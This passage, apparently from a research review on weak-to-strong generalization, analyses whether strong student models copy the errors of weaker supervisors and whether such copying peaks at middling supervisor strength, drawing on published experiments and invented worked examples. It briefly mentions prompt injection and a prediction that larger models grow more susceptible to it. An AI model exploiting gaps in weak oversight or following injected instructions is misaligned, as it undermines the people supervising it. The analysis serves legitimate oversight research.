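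Yao and colleagues tested longer training on a dataset of paired chat replies, in which the model picks the less harmful reply. The smallest GPT-2 model supervised three larger ones using 4,000 labels, as did the smallest model in Pythia, a family of open language models. With more epochs, the larger students' accuracy fell towards their supervisors'. The largest GPT-2 student dropped below its supervisor's 90.95%, which Yao and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the weak labels. Since a perfect copy would also score 90.95%, the student must have added mistakes of its own, perhaps by memorizing individual labels over many passes.

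### How many labels a Bayesian student needs

There is a general argument that a strong enough student should eventually learn even a very weak supervisor's errors. A Bayesian student starts with a probability for each hypothesis about its labels and updates on each one. Suppose it has two hypotheses: that the labels are true except for random errors at a rate $\rho$, and that they are whatever the supervisor's rule produces. Since the rule determines every label, the second hypothesis always predicts them better. The first wastes an average of

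$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits on each label. If the student initially thinks the supervisor's rule less likely by a factor of $2^K$, it switches to imitation after about $K/H(\rho)$ labels. $K$ is small for a simple shortcut and large for an irregular set of mistakes.

Suppose three invented supervisors are wrong on 45%, 25% and 10% of questions, with $K$ equal to 50,000, 200 and 5,000 respectively. The student starts copying their errors after about 50,000, 250 and 11,000 labels. With 1,000 labels, it copies only the middling supervisor's errors, so there is a danger zone at middling strength. With 100,000 labels, it copies the errors of all three, and better supervisors produce better students. The outcome depends mostly on $K$, because $H$ only falls from 0.99 to 0.47 between the weakest supervisor and the strongest. In this setting, the mid-strength hypothesis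 is the claim that middling supervisors' errors are the simplest to describe in the student's terms.

The argument correctly describes the limit for the linear students that copy their supervisors once they have enough labels, and Busbridge and colleagues' result suggests the same for language models. Its weak point is the assumption that the student can represent the supervisor's rule. A student may be able to represent every pattern the supervisor uses but not the supervisor's combination of them. A larger model may also start with a stronger bias toward the right answer, which raises $K$, and a few epochs may supply too few labels to overcome it. That would explain why Burns and colleagues' larger students copied fewer errors.

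Giving each weak label half weight would only double the number of labels needed for the student to switch to imitating the supervisor's errors. To prevent imitation altogether, a developer would have to keep the total weight of the weak labels below $K$, however many there are. Nobody has measured $K$ for a real supervisor.

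## Whether copyable errors peak at middling strength or keep growing

Nobody has measured how simple real supervisors' errors are, so the evidence on the mid-strength hypothesis is mostly indirect. It concerns how models' mistakes change as the models improve, and it supports two accounts. In the first, mid-sized models adopt shortcuts that small models are too weak to use and large models no longer rely on, so the share of supervisor errors that students copy is highest for mid-strength supervisors. In the second, that share keeps rising until the supervisor is nearly as strong as the student, because similar models have similar features and make similar mistakes.

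### Shortcuts that mid-sized models adopt

The evidence that copyable errors peak at middling strength is several years old. The Inverse Scaling Prize sought tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, and eleven of its more than eighty entries won prizes. One winner, Redefine, has the model treat a sum as text and give its first digit. For 998+109 the answer is 9, but a model that does the addition gets 1,107 and answers 1.

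The contest used models with up to 280 billion parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, fell throughout on four, and rose throughout on one.

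Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains a distractor, a second task that a model may do instead of the intended one. Small models can do neither and score around chance. Medium-sized models can do the distractor, so they score worse than small ones, and large models can ignore it. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. If it is right, errors go from noise-like to systematic and then become rare, as they would have to for copyable errors to peak at middling strength.

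A supervisor can go through this sequence while its overall accuracy rises. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a shortcut gives the right answer on all but 20 of them. A small supervisor gets 45 questions wrong at random, a mid-sized one follows the shortcut and gets those 20 wrong, and a large one gets 5 wrong. Overall accuracy rises from 55% to 80% to 95%, but accuracy on the 20 questions where the shortcut fails drops from about 55% to zero and then recovers. The prize tasks resemble a test made up only of such questions.

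The judges picked tasks partly for how strongly performance fell as models got larger, so the results are weak evidence of how common such traps are in ordinary data.

The models also answered from a prompt, without fine-tuning, whereas a weak supervisor usually trains on thousands of true labels that show it which task to do. Adding just one worked example to the prompt changed the trend on the four tasks where PaLM had kept getting worse with size. Accuracy became U-shaped on three of them, dipping at middle sizes, and flat on Redefine. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose steadily with size on four tasks, although on Redefine this was only because the small models did worse than before. Nobody appears to have tested whether the dip survives fine-tuning.

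The large models' recovery was also often modest. On many of the U-shaped tasks, the largest PaLM model did no better than the smallest, or did worse. Recovery shows only that the supervisor makes fewer errors. The copied share depends on the errors that remain, and a strong supervisor's last few mistakes may follow a subtler rule that the student can also learn. The U-shaped results are therefore more direct evidence about the total amount of rule-based error, $\varphi E$, than about $\varphi$.

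*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a later paper on the prize tasks, reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 reversed the decline on one of them, Hindsight Neglect, but says it is unclear whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as the earlier models. Performance on another prize task, about prompt injection (an attack that hides instructions in text a model is supposed to process), showed the opposite pattern, first improving with size and then declining. The paper predicts that susceptibility to these attacks will keep growing with scale. Larger models make this error more often, which fits the growth account better.

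These models are now several generations old. Current models may solve most of the prize tasks easily, but we would still not know which shortcuts today's mid-sized models use.

The results show that mid-sized models sometimes follow shortcuts, but neither paper trained a student on the models' answers, so it remains open whether a stronger student would copy those shortcuts. A student large enough to ignore the distractor might also not learn the errors it causes in the training labels, since Burns and colleagues' larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors.

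### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

For the growth account, the main evidence comes from Goel and colleagues, who built a measure of similarity based on overlapping mistakes. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

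The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the probability that the models give the same answer if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. It is the average over questions of

$$\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

where $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what two independent models would reach if they put the same average probability on the right answer as the real ones do. For yes-or-no questions it is

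$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)$$

A $\kappa$ of 0 means that the models agree no more often than independent ones would, and 1 is the highest possible value.

Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and a student on 80%, and both always give definite answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 62% of questions. If they actually agree on 74%, then $\kappa$ is 0.12/0.38, or about 0.32. They are then both wrong on 12% of questions, so the student is wrong on 40% of the questions the supervisor gets wrong, twice its overall error rate of 20%.

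### How well similarity predicted improvement

Goel and colleagues trained their students with the confidence loss. Across all pairs and tasks, the correlation between $\kappa$ before training and the student's improvement was −0.85.

They measured improvement from the student's own starting point, after training only a simple classifier on top of it, and not from the supervisor's accuracy as elsewhere in the literature. The students started below their supervisors, as the averages over all the runs show:

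| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before weak-to-strong training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after weak-to-strong training | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |

A student that starts far below its supervisor has more room to improve and also tends to disagree with it more. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy, the correlation between similarity and improvement shrank to −0.35. It was still statistically significant, but similarity accounted for only about 12% of the remaining variation, compared with 72% of the total before the control.

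A bigger problem with using this result to support the growth account is that similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models on the same task. The correlation therefore mainly reflects differences between tasks, whereas the hypothesis is about the effect of replacing one supervisor with another.

A more detailed breakdown by Goel and colleagues gives something close to the copied share. It covers only the test questions that the supervisor got wrong and a version of the student trained on true labels got right. The table shows how often the weakly trained student repeated the supervisor's mistake on these questions, averaged over the 15 tasks. Each figure is 100% minus the student's accuracy on them, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

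| Supervisor | Student: Gemma 2 9B | Student: Llama 3.1 8B | Student: Qwen2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.0% | 27.7% | 25.0% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.6% | 27.9% | 26.7% | 28.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.0% | 26.6% | 22.8% | 26.1% |
| Phi-2 | 32.1% | 31.0% | 28.9% | 30.7% |

The copied share hardly changes from one supervisor to another. Goel and colleagues average the supervisors' own accuracies over all the pairs, so the table cannot show whether the small differences vary with supervisor strength. The three same-family pairs were all within a point of what the averages for their supervisor and student would predict, although models from the same family might be expected to share more features and therefore more mistakes.

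The student would have made some of these repeated mistakes without copying the supervisor, since training the same model on a different random half of the true labels changed about 11% of its answers. The student repeated about 44% of the supervisor's mistakes on the examples it trained on, compared with 28% on new questions, so some of what it learned from the wrong labels evidently did not generalize.

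### Similarity and capability

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate groups had higher similarity on both sets, and question difficulty did not explain the trend.

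A higher $\kappa$ does not by itself mean that the models share more errors in total. If two models both have an error rate of $e$ on yes-or-no questions, the share of one model's mistakes that the other also makes is

$$e + \kappa(1-e)$$

The first term is what chance would produce. For two models that are wrong 40% of the time with a $\kappa$ of 0.1, the share is 46%, of which 6 points are above chance. For two that are wrong 10% of the time with a $\kappa$ of 0.3, it is 37%, of which 27 points are above chance. Multiplying the part above chance by the error rate gives 2.4% of all questions in the first case and 2.7% in the second, so tripling the similarity barely makes up for the drop in errors. In the earlier model, this means $\varphi$ grows steeply while $\varphi E$ hardly changes.

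The trend also describes pairs of similarly strong models, with two strong models resembling each other more than two weak models do. A weak-to-strong experiment instead compares supervisors of different strengths with a single student. A supervisor would plausibly come to resemble the student as it caught up, but Goel and colleagues did not measure this.

Training matters as well as capability. As base models, trained only to predict text, Falcon3 7B had a $\kappa$ of 0.04 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.02 with Mistral 7B. For the versions trained further to follow instructions, the figures were 0.17 and 0.16. Goel and colleagues suspect that developers use similar instruction data. If so, a supervisor's errors could become more like the student's without the supervisor getting better at the task.

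Mistakes that a supervisor and student share can do harm even if the student copies nothing. In another experiment, nine models marked the answers of 39 others as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. If a supervisor labels the student's own answers as right or wrong, a near-peer supervisor may approve the mistakes they share, and the student then keeps them.

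### Overlap between the models' features

The growth account also has some theoretical support. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a supervisor and a student that could both do the task almost perfectly with enough data. The supervisor makes mistakes mainly because it trained on $n$ noisy labels. It uses $d_w$ independent directions in its features, the student uses $d_s$, and the overlap $d_\wedge$ measures how many they share.

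Dong and colleagues illustrate this with the task of identifying a car's make from a photograph. The supervisor might use the car's shape and the student might use the logo. The supervisor's errors then depend on features of the shape, which are almost unrelated to the logo, so they are like random noise to the student. If both models used the shape, the student could learn the errors.

If the noise in the labels has variance $\sigma^2$ and the student trains on $N$ weak labels, the errors due to noise are

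$$\text{supervisor's error} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\,d_w$$

$$\text{student's error} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\Big(d_\wedge + \frac{d_s}{N}(d_w-d_\wedge)\Big)$$

The student keeps the error in the shared directions, however many weak labels it has. In the directions it does not share, the error shrinks as $N$ grows. With unlimited weak labels, the copied share is simply

$$\varphi = \frac{d_\wedge}{d_w}$$

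the fraction of the supervisor's directions that the student shares.

This formula does not depend on $n$, so giving the same supervisor more true labels reduces its noise-driven error without changing the share that the student copies. A real supervisor also has systematic error because its features cannot express the target exactly, and more data does not remove that error. In the worst case that Dong and colleagues' bound allows, the student copies all of it. The table below applies this to an invented supervisor with 200 directions, 20 of them shared with the student. The noise variance is 0.1 and the supervisor's lowest achievable error is 0.01. The student has unlimited weak labels and features that can express the target perfectly.

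| Supervisor's true labels | Supervisor's error | Copied share | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.121 | 0.25 | 0.030 |
| 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.55 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.85 | 0.010 |

The copied share grows steadily, as the growth account predicts, because the noise disappears, leaving the systematic error. The student still improves each time. In Dong and colleagues' experiments too, PGR could fall as the supervisor trained on more true labels.

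Copied errors can instead keep growing if the supervisor improves through better pretraining. Earlier research that Dong and colleagues cite found that better pretrained models need fewer directions for a task. Suppose a supervisor with 1,000 true labels goes from 200 directions, 20 of them shared with the student, to 100 directions, 50 of them shared. With a noise variance of 1 and no systematic error, its error falls from 0.250 to 0.111, but the student's error rises from 0.025 to 0.056. In this model, the student's error depends mainly on the number of shared directions. It would be highest, at 0.111, if the supervisor had exactly the same features as the student, because the student would then copy all of the supervisor's error. The risk would therefore be greatest with a near peer, not a mid-strength supervisor. These numbers are invented, and they ignore systematic error, which a weaker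 supervisor would probably have more of.

Dong and colleagues confirmed the effect of overlap in simulations where the student used 100 directions and the supervisor 200. PGR was higher with an overlap of 10 than with 50 or 90. They also tested real models that estimated people's ages from face photographs. The student was CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with text, and the supervisors were five ResNet image classifiers with between 18 and 152 layers. PGR tended to be higher when a smaller fraction of the supervisor's directions overlapped with the student's.

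This second result is hard to interpret. The models have different numbers of features, so Dong and colleagues used a random rotation to match them up when estimating the overlap. The expected overlap after a random rotation depends only on how many directions and features the models have, not on whether the features represent the same things. The experiment is therefore evidence that the number of directions matters, but weak evidence about shared features.

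### What the supervisor cannot learn and the student can

A third possibility is that the copied share falls all the way as supervisors improve. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give an example in which this happens. In their theory, each model can express some patterns of labels through the main components of its features and not others. Let $P_w$ be the matrix that takes the true labels $y$ and keeps the part that the supervisor can express. The rest, $(I-P_w)y$, becomes the supervisor's error. The corresponding matrix for the student, $P_s$, then picks out the part of that error that the student can express. For $\hat n$ weakly labelled examples,

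$$\text{student's distance from the ceiling} \approx \frac{1}{\hat n}\,\big\|P_s(I-P_w)\,y\big\|^2$$

where the distance is the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. If the ceiling is nearly perfect, this is the student's error, so it plays the same role as $\varphi E$. A stronger supervisor can express more of the labels, which tends to shrink it.

In the example, the student's main feature is the true answer, and the supervisor's mixes the true answer with noise. As in random feature networks, the supervisor predicts only a fraction of the truth, and the student copies this shortfall but filters out the noise. A supervisor with error $E$ therefore gives a student with error $E^2$. The share of the supervisor's error that the student copies is $E$, so it falls steadily as the supervisor improves. The student reaches this error even though it fits the weak labels on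 its training examples almost perfectly.

The example and Dong and colleagues' formulas give different results because the supervisor's mistakes have different sources. In the example, the mistakes come from noise in the supervisor's main feature, while the student's main feature is the true answer. As the supervisor's main feature gets closer to the true answer, the shortfall shrinks relative to the noise that the student filters out, so the student copies a smaller share of the mistakes. In Dong and colleagues' model, the mistakes come mainly from noisy training labels and lie along the supervisor's features. The more of those features the student shares, the larger the share of the mistakes it copies.

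Xue and colleagues turned their formula into a measure that needs no labels. They calculate the size of $P_s(I-P_w)$, which is the largest effect it could have for any labels of a given size, and check whether it predicts the error of students trained by different supervisors. They kept the student the same within each of three experiments:

| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | What the student trained |
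|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a model of molecules | 150 small transformers | Three physical properties of molecules | Final layer |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | Two sets of moral judgements | Final layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | All weights |

The two language experiments used 52 models, counting the students. The measure had a strong rank correlation with the student's error in all three experiments, including the one with full fine-tuning, which the theory does not cover. That experiment used the pretrained model's internal activations as a rough substitute for fixed features.

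Model size predicted the student's error much less well than the measure did. Among the supervisors of Qwen-7B with smaller internal activations, size correlated poorly with the error, while the measure still tracked it. In the molecular experiment, some transformers with a width of 64 produced better students than some with a width of 128. Xue and colleagues think this was probably because the smaller ones had been pretrained for longer. A smaller supervisor that produces a better student therefore does not necessarily support the mid-strength hypothesis, because it may also be the more accurate supervisor.

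The correlation is not evidence for either account over the other. The measure is a proxy for the total error that the student copies, which usually falls as the supervisor improves. Finding out how the copied share changes would require dividing the student's extra error by the supervisor's own error, and the results are not presented that way.

### Where the accounts disagree

Under both the peak account and the growth account, the copied share rises between weak and mid-strength supervisors. The accounts differ on what happens beyond mid-strength. The table uses the same three invented supervisors as before, with errors of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10, and adds a row for a copied share that falls as in Xue and colleagues' example.

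| Account | Copied share under the weak, middling and strong supervisor | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.12, 0.15, 0.03 |
| Growth | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.12, 0.15, 0.09 |
| Decline | 0.40, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.16, 0.06, 0.01 |

Middling supervisors produce the worst students under both the peak and the growth account, so observing that result would not settle which one is right. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need to measure the copied share for supervisors close to the student in strength. PGR is noisiest there, so counting the mistakes the student repeats, beyond those expected by chance, would work better.

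None of these studies measured the copied share across the full range of supervisor strength. Goel and colleagues used only supervisors much smaller than their students, so near peers were left out. Goel and colleagues also dropped three weaker supervisors from the analysis because, on some tasks, they were less accurate than the untrained student and made it worse. Xue and colleagues tested many more supervisors but did not report the copied share. The PaLM models covered a wide range of sizes but did not supervise any students.

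The accounts may also describe different mistakes made by the same supervisor. Mid-sized supervisors might use a shortcut that larger ones don't, while the blind spots shared with the student make up a growing part of the remaining errors as supervisors get larger. The share of errors the student copies could then rise, dip as the shortcut disappears, and rise again as the supervisor nears the student's level. An experiment with only three supervisor sizes could easily miss this pattern.

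## What happened when supervisor strength was varied

No published experiment appears to have been designed to test the mid-strength hypothesis. The closest evidence comes from Burns and colleagues and Charikar and colleagues, who trained students under supervisors of several sizes for other reasons. Both teams covered a range wide enough to reveal a large danger zone, but neither separated the mistakes a student copied from those it would have made anyway, which a test of the hypothesis requires.

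### Measuring excess copying

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a student that misses a question its supervisor missed always gives the same answer as the supervisor. The share of the supervisor's errors that the student repeats is therefore the student's error rate on those questions. Some of them are hard for any model, though, and the student might have missed them even with perfect labels. The strong ceiling shows roughly how many. Subtracting its error rate on the same questions gives the excess copying:

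$$\text{excess copying} = \text{student's error rate} - \text{ceiling's error rate, on questions the supervisor got wrong}$$

Suppose two invented supervisors label a test of 1,000 questions.

| | Weaker supervisor | Better supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's errors | 250 | 100 |
| Ceiling also wrong on | 50 (20%) | 50 (50%) |
| Student also wrong on | 150 (60%) | 70 (70%) |
| Excess copying | 40 points | 20 points |

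The student repeats a larger share of the better supervisor's errors, but the excess copying is only half as large. The better supervisor misses mostly hard questions, and the ceiling misses half of those too, so the labels don't cause most of the student's mistakes on those questions.

Goel and colleagues used a similar measure, counting repeated mistakes only on questions the ceiling got right. If the student in the example misses everything the ceiling misses, it repeats 100 of the weaker supervisor's 200 errors on the remaining questions (50%) and 20 of the better supervisor's 50 (40%). This measure also falls, but less steeply.

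Excess copying is harder to measure for better supervisors because they make fewer errors to count. In the example, the sampling error is about 3 points for the weaker supervisor and 4 for the better one. For a near-peer supervisor with 20 errors, it would be about 9 points. Retraining the ceiling on different examples also changes some of its answers, so averaging over several ceilings would give a better baseline.

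PGR also uses the ceiling, but it can give a very different impression. Suppose the ceiling gets 80 of the 1,000 questions wrong, and the student is exactly as accurate as the ceiling on questions its supervisor got right. The student then makes 180 mistakes under the weaker supervisor and 100 under the better one. Its PGR drops from 41% to 0, even though it copies less and is far more accurate under the better supervisor. PGR is also noisy this close to the ceiling, where ten fewer mistakes by the student would raise PGR from 0 to 50%.

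If $e$ is the supervisor's error rate and $c$ is the ceiling's, the same assumption gives

$$\text{excess copying} = (1-\text{PGR})\Big(1-\frac{c}{e}\Big)$$

We can use this to estimate how copying changes in experiments that report only PGR. The estimate is rough, particularly for near-peer supervisors, because a student that copies a good supervisor also learns correct answers that the ceiling model would have missed.

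### Supervisor size on language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues paired supervisors and students of many sizes. The table shows how much of the performance gap the students recovered with plain fine-tuning.

| Task | PGR with the smallest supervisors | As the supervisor gets larger | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% | Rises | Rises, often to above 50% |
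| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 | Rises, to above 40% for some small gaps | Falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10% | Almost never exceeds 20% | Roughly constant |

On the language tasks, the trend goes against all three versions of the hypothesis. As long as PGR rises with the supervisor's accuracy, the student improves and the estimated copying falls. For example, if the ceiling's error rate is 10%, a supervisor with a 40% error rate and a PGR of 25% gives a student with a 32.5% error rate and, by the formula above, about 56 points of excess copying. A supervisor with a 20% error rate and a PGR of 50% gives a student with a 15% error rate and 25 points of excess copying.

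PGR could rise overall and still dip at one or two supervisor sizes. The paper does not mention a dip, but it discusses the general trend and not the result at each size. It also summarizes the 22 language datasets by their median, which could smooth out dips if supervisors adopt shortcuts at different sizes on different datasets. The paper does plot each dataset separately, but it replaces the names with numbers for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check whether an odd curve belongs to a dataset with a known shortcut.

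The chess results conflict with the idea that very weak supervisors are harmless because they err at random. The supervisor labelled each puzzle with the move it considered most likely, and the student trained on 50,000 of these labels. With the smallest supervisors, students recovered almost none of the gap, and larger students were hardly more accurate than smaller ones. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. The models had seen many chess games in pretraining, so training on poor labels apparently made them worse at something they could already do.

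The low PGR in reward modelling is partly due to the training method. When Burns and colleagues first trained the models to predict the text of the conversations, without using data on which reply people preferred, PGR rose by about 10 to 20 points.

The three tasks also used different training recipes, which makes them hard to compare. Students trained for two epochs on the language tasks, five on chess and one on reward modelling, and only the language students stopped early. Since students tend to copy more as training goes on, the poor chess results may partly come from the longer training.

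#### How much room the results leave for a danger zone

When PGR under a weak supervisor is low, even a modestly better supervisor is more accurate than the weak one's student. Students almost never did worse than their own supervisors in these experiments, so the better supervisor's student would almost always be more accurate too. Any danger zone in reward modelling would therefore have to lie between supervisors of quite similar accuracy.

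A stronger supervisor could more easily produce a worse student under the confidence loss. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped much less when the gap between supervisor and student was small, and sometimes made the student worse. Suppose the ceiling is 90% accurate. A supervisor with 60% accuracy and a PGR of 80% gives a student that is 84% accurate, while one with 78% accuracy and a PGR of only 40% gives a student that is 82.8% accurate. Burns and colleagues do not report such a reversal, and the 40% is invented, but the example shows that a method that works best for large gaps could make mid-strength supervisors produce worse students than weak ones do, even if plain fine-tuning doesn't.

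In another experiment, the student was not fine-tuned and received the supervisor's labels only as five worked examples in the prompt. On average over seven language tasks, students did better with labels from stronger supervisors. This agrees with the fine-tuning results, although five labels can hardly convey a complicated pattern of errors.

### Larger students copy fewer errors

Larger students agreed less with their supervisors on all three tasks, which is the main evidence against a serious copying problem. On the language tasks, the decline was especially strong on questions that the supervisor got wrong. It also appeared when Burns and colleagues measured disagreement by cross-entropy instead of counting answers. They suggest that it is hard for pretrained models to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. They also cite earlier research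 in which models had difficulty reproducing another model's predictions even with enough capacity to do so.

If copying depends mainly on the capability gap, a given student should copy more from stronger supervisors, because the gap is smaller. That would support the growth account rather than a peak at mid-strength supervisors.

But agreement on the supervisor's errors is the student's raw error rate on those questions, which would fall with student size even if copying stayed the same, because larger models make fewer mistakes of their own. Suppose a supervisor gets 250 questions wrong. A small student gets 175 of them wrong and its ceiling gets 125 wrong, while a large student gets 125 wrong and its ceiling gets 25 wrong. The large student repeats 50% of the supervisor's errors and the small student 70%, but the large student's excess copying, the gap between its error rate and its ceiling's,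 is 40 points instead of 20. Burns and colleagues trained a ceiling for every student size, so they could have made this comparison, but their discussion of agreement uses the raw rates.

PGR accounts for the ceiling, but its rise with student size on the language tasks doesn't settle the question either. If the supervisor's error rate is 30%, a student with a PGR of 30% and a ceiling error rate of 20% has excess copying of about 23 points, while a larger student with a PGR of 50% and a ceiling error rate of 5% has about 42 points. The larger student has more excess copying, even though it recovers a larger share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, because its gap is 25 points wide rather than 10.

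On chess, larger students agreed less with their supervisors but recovered less of the gap. A chess position allows many wrong moves, unlike a yes-or-no question, so a student can stop copying its supervisor's wrong move and still play another wrong one. To measure imitation on tasks like this, an experimenter would need to count how often the student gives the supervisor's exact wrong answer and subtract how often the ceiling model gives that same answer.

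The confidence loss gives clearer evidence that students can learn to ignore their supervisors' errors. It reduced student-supervisor agreement mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a few cases, the student agreed with the true answers more often than with its supervisor's labels.

#### Whether the trend would hold for human supervisors

Burns and colleagues are cautious about their result because future models will have had far more practice at predicting people than the students had at predicting small language models. A human supervisor's mistakes may therefore be easier for such models to copy, a problem the researchers call imitation saliency.

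The argument is plausible, and the experiments with artificial errors partly support it, since students copied far more when the supervisor's errors were easy to predict. But those experiments do not show that larger models find human errors easier to predict than smaller models do. Burns and colleagues propose checking whether results stay similar when, for example, third graders supervise today's strongest models. Finding out whether the decline in copying reverses would require comparing students of several sizes, all trained on the same human labels.

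Imitation saliency suggests another reason to expect a peak at middling strength. Ordinary adults probably write much more of the text that models learn from than young children or leading experts do, so a model may represent adults' common misconceptions better than the other groups' mistakes and copy them more readily. Unlike the idea that middling supervisors rely on shortcuts, this explanation depends on how much text by each group the model has learned from. It is a guess, and nobody appears to have tested it.

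### Eight supervisors for predicting properties of molecules

Charikar and colleagues published the student's error for each of eight supervisors, which allows a direct check for a danger zone. The student was MolBERT, a language model for molecules with 12 layers and a hidden size of 768 (the number of values it uses to represent each piece of the input). It had pretrained for 100 epochs on a large set of molecules. The supervisors had two layers and hidden sizes from 8 to 96, and had pretrained for only two epochs. For each task, the student and the supervisors kept their features frozen and trained only a final linear layer.

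The three tasks were to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water (the Lipop dataset), how well it dissolves in water (ESOL), and the energy change when it enters water (FreeSolv). The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the student's error against the true values across three splits of the data.

| Supervisor's hidden size | Lipop | ESOL | FreeSolv |
|---|---|---|---|
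| 8 | 1.240 ± 0.031 | 3.42 ± 0.08 | 10.4 ± 1.6 |
| 12 | 1.187 ± 0.030 | 3.44 ± 0.14 | 9.5 ± 2.5 |
| 16 | 1.195 ± 0.048 | 1.88 ± 0.22 | 7.4 ± 1.1 |
| 24 | 1.120 ± 0.026 | 1.63 ± 0.31 | 6.6 ± 1.3 |
| 32 | 1.130 ± 0.022 | 1.66 ± 0.22 | 5.0 ± 0.6 |
| 48 | 1.129 ± 0.042 | 1.46 ± 0.19 | 4.5 ± 0.4 |
| 64 | 1.144 ± 0.012 | 1.52 ± 0.23 | 3.8 ± 0.6 |
| 96 | 1.071 ± 0.049 | 1.39 ± 0.09 | 4.8 ± 2.3 |

On Lipop, the student's error falls until the supervisor reaches a hidden size of 24, rises slightly between 24 and 64, and then falls to its lowest value at 96. The most demanding version of the hypothesis predicts this shape, but the rise from 24 to 64 is only 0.023, about the same as the standard deviation across splits at 24. With three splits at each size, the difference is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance, especially since there are many pairs of sizes to choose from.

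The other two datasets don't show a consistent bump either. On ESOL, the error rises slightly at three points but falls steeply overall. On FreeSolv, it rises only in the last step, from 64 to 96, where results vary widely across splits. Across the three datasets, the student's error rises in 7 of the 21 steps from one supervisor to the next larger one. Each rise is smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations involved.

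The students' error rises on both Lipop and ESOL when the supervisor's hidden size increases from 24 to 32 and from 48 to 64. These shared rises may not reflect a real pattern, because the same pretrained supervisors labelled both datasets. If the supervisors with hidden sizes of 32 and 64 happened to come out of pretraining slightly worse than expected, their students would do worse on both. The standard deviations would not reveal this because they cover only variation between data splits, not between pretraining runs.

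These results are evidence against a large danger zone in this setting. On Lipop, a bump of about 0.05, roughly a third of the total improvement from the smallest supervisor to the largest, would probably have stood out from the noise, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed.

These results provide much less evidence about the other two versions of the hypothesis. The published tables give the supervisor's error minus the misfit, but not the supervisor's error itself or the ceiling's error, so readers cannot use them to calculate the copied share or PGR at each size. Hidden size is also only a proxy for supervisor accuracy.

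The supervisors were also all well below MolBERT in strength, since even the largest was small and briefly trained by comparison. One in the middle of the range may therefore still be very weak relative to the student. The experiment also trained only the student's last layer, and full fine-tuning might let the student learn shortcuts that its frozen features cannot express.

Charikar and colleagues also varied the supervisor's size for scoring school essays, using small versions of the language model BERT with different widths and depths. But they plotted gain against misfit, which shows how much each student improved on its supervisor but not whether students of mid-strength supervisors did worse than the rest.

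### A replication with one small supervisor

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, using a Qwen1.5 model with half a billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model with eight billion. On four of the 25 datasets, every model scored almost perfectly, so there was no gap to recover. PGR was above zero on the other 21. This makes it unlikely that weak-to-strong generalization occurs only in OpenAI's models. The experiments used only one supervisor and one student, so they don't measure how copying changes with supervisor strength.

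The replication also tested the confidence loss. The student did better with it than with plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss helps mainly when the gap between the models is large, and EleutherAI notes that their results would predict only a small effect for two models this close in size.

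One of EleutherAI's additional experiments in effect varied the supervisor's strength. After the Llama student had trained on Qwen's labels, it relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of Llama trained on the new labels. The researchers did this twice. The first student was better than Qwen, so each new copy had a better supervisor than the original student had, but the copies did not consistently outperform the original.

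This fits the growth account, under which a student copies most of the errors of a supervisor with the same features. EleutherAI points out that a copy that imitates its supervisor perfectly does no worse than the supervisor, so this procedure has low risk but also low potential gain. The evidence is limited because the new supervisor had learned from Qwen, so it was not an independent near peer, and its labels probably contained some of Qwen's mistakes along with its own.

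### Errors where the supervisor is uncertain

A student can also make serious mistakes on questions where its supervisor has no firm opinion to copy. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, studied such blind spots in models that choose between two replies to a prompt. They score a model's confidence in the reply that people preferred as

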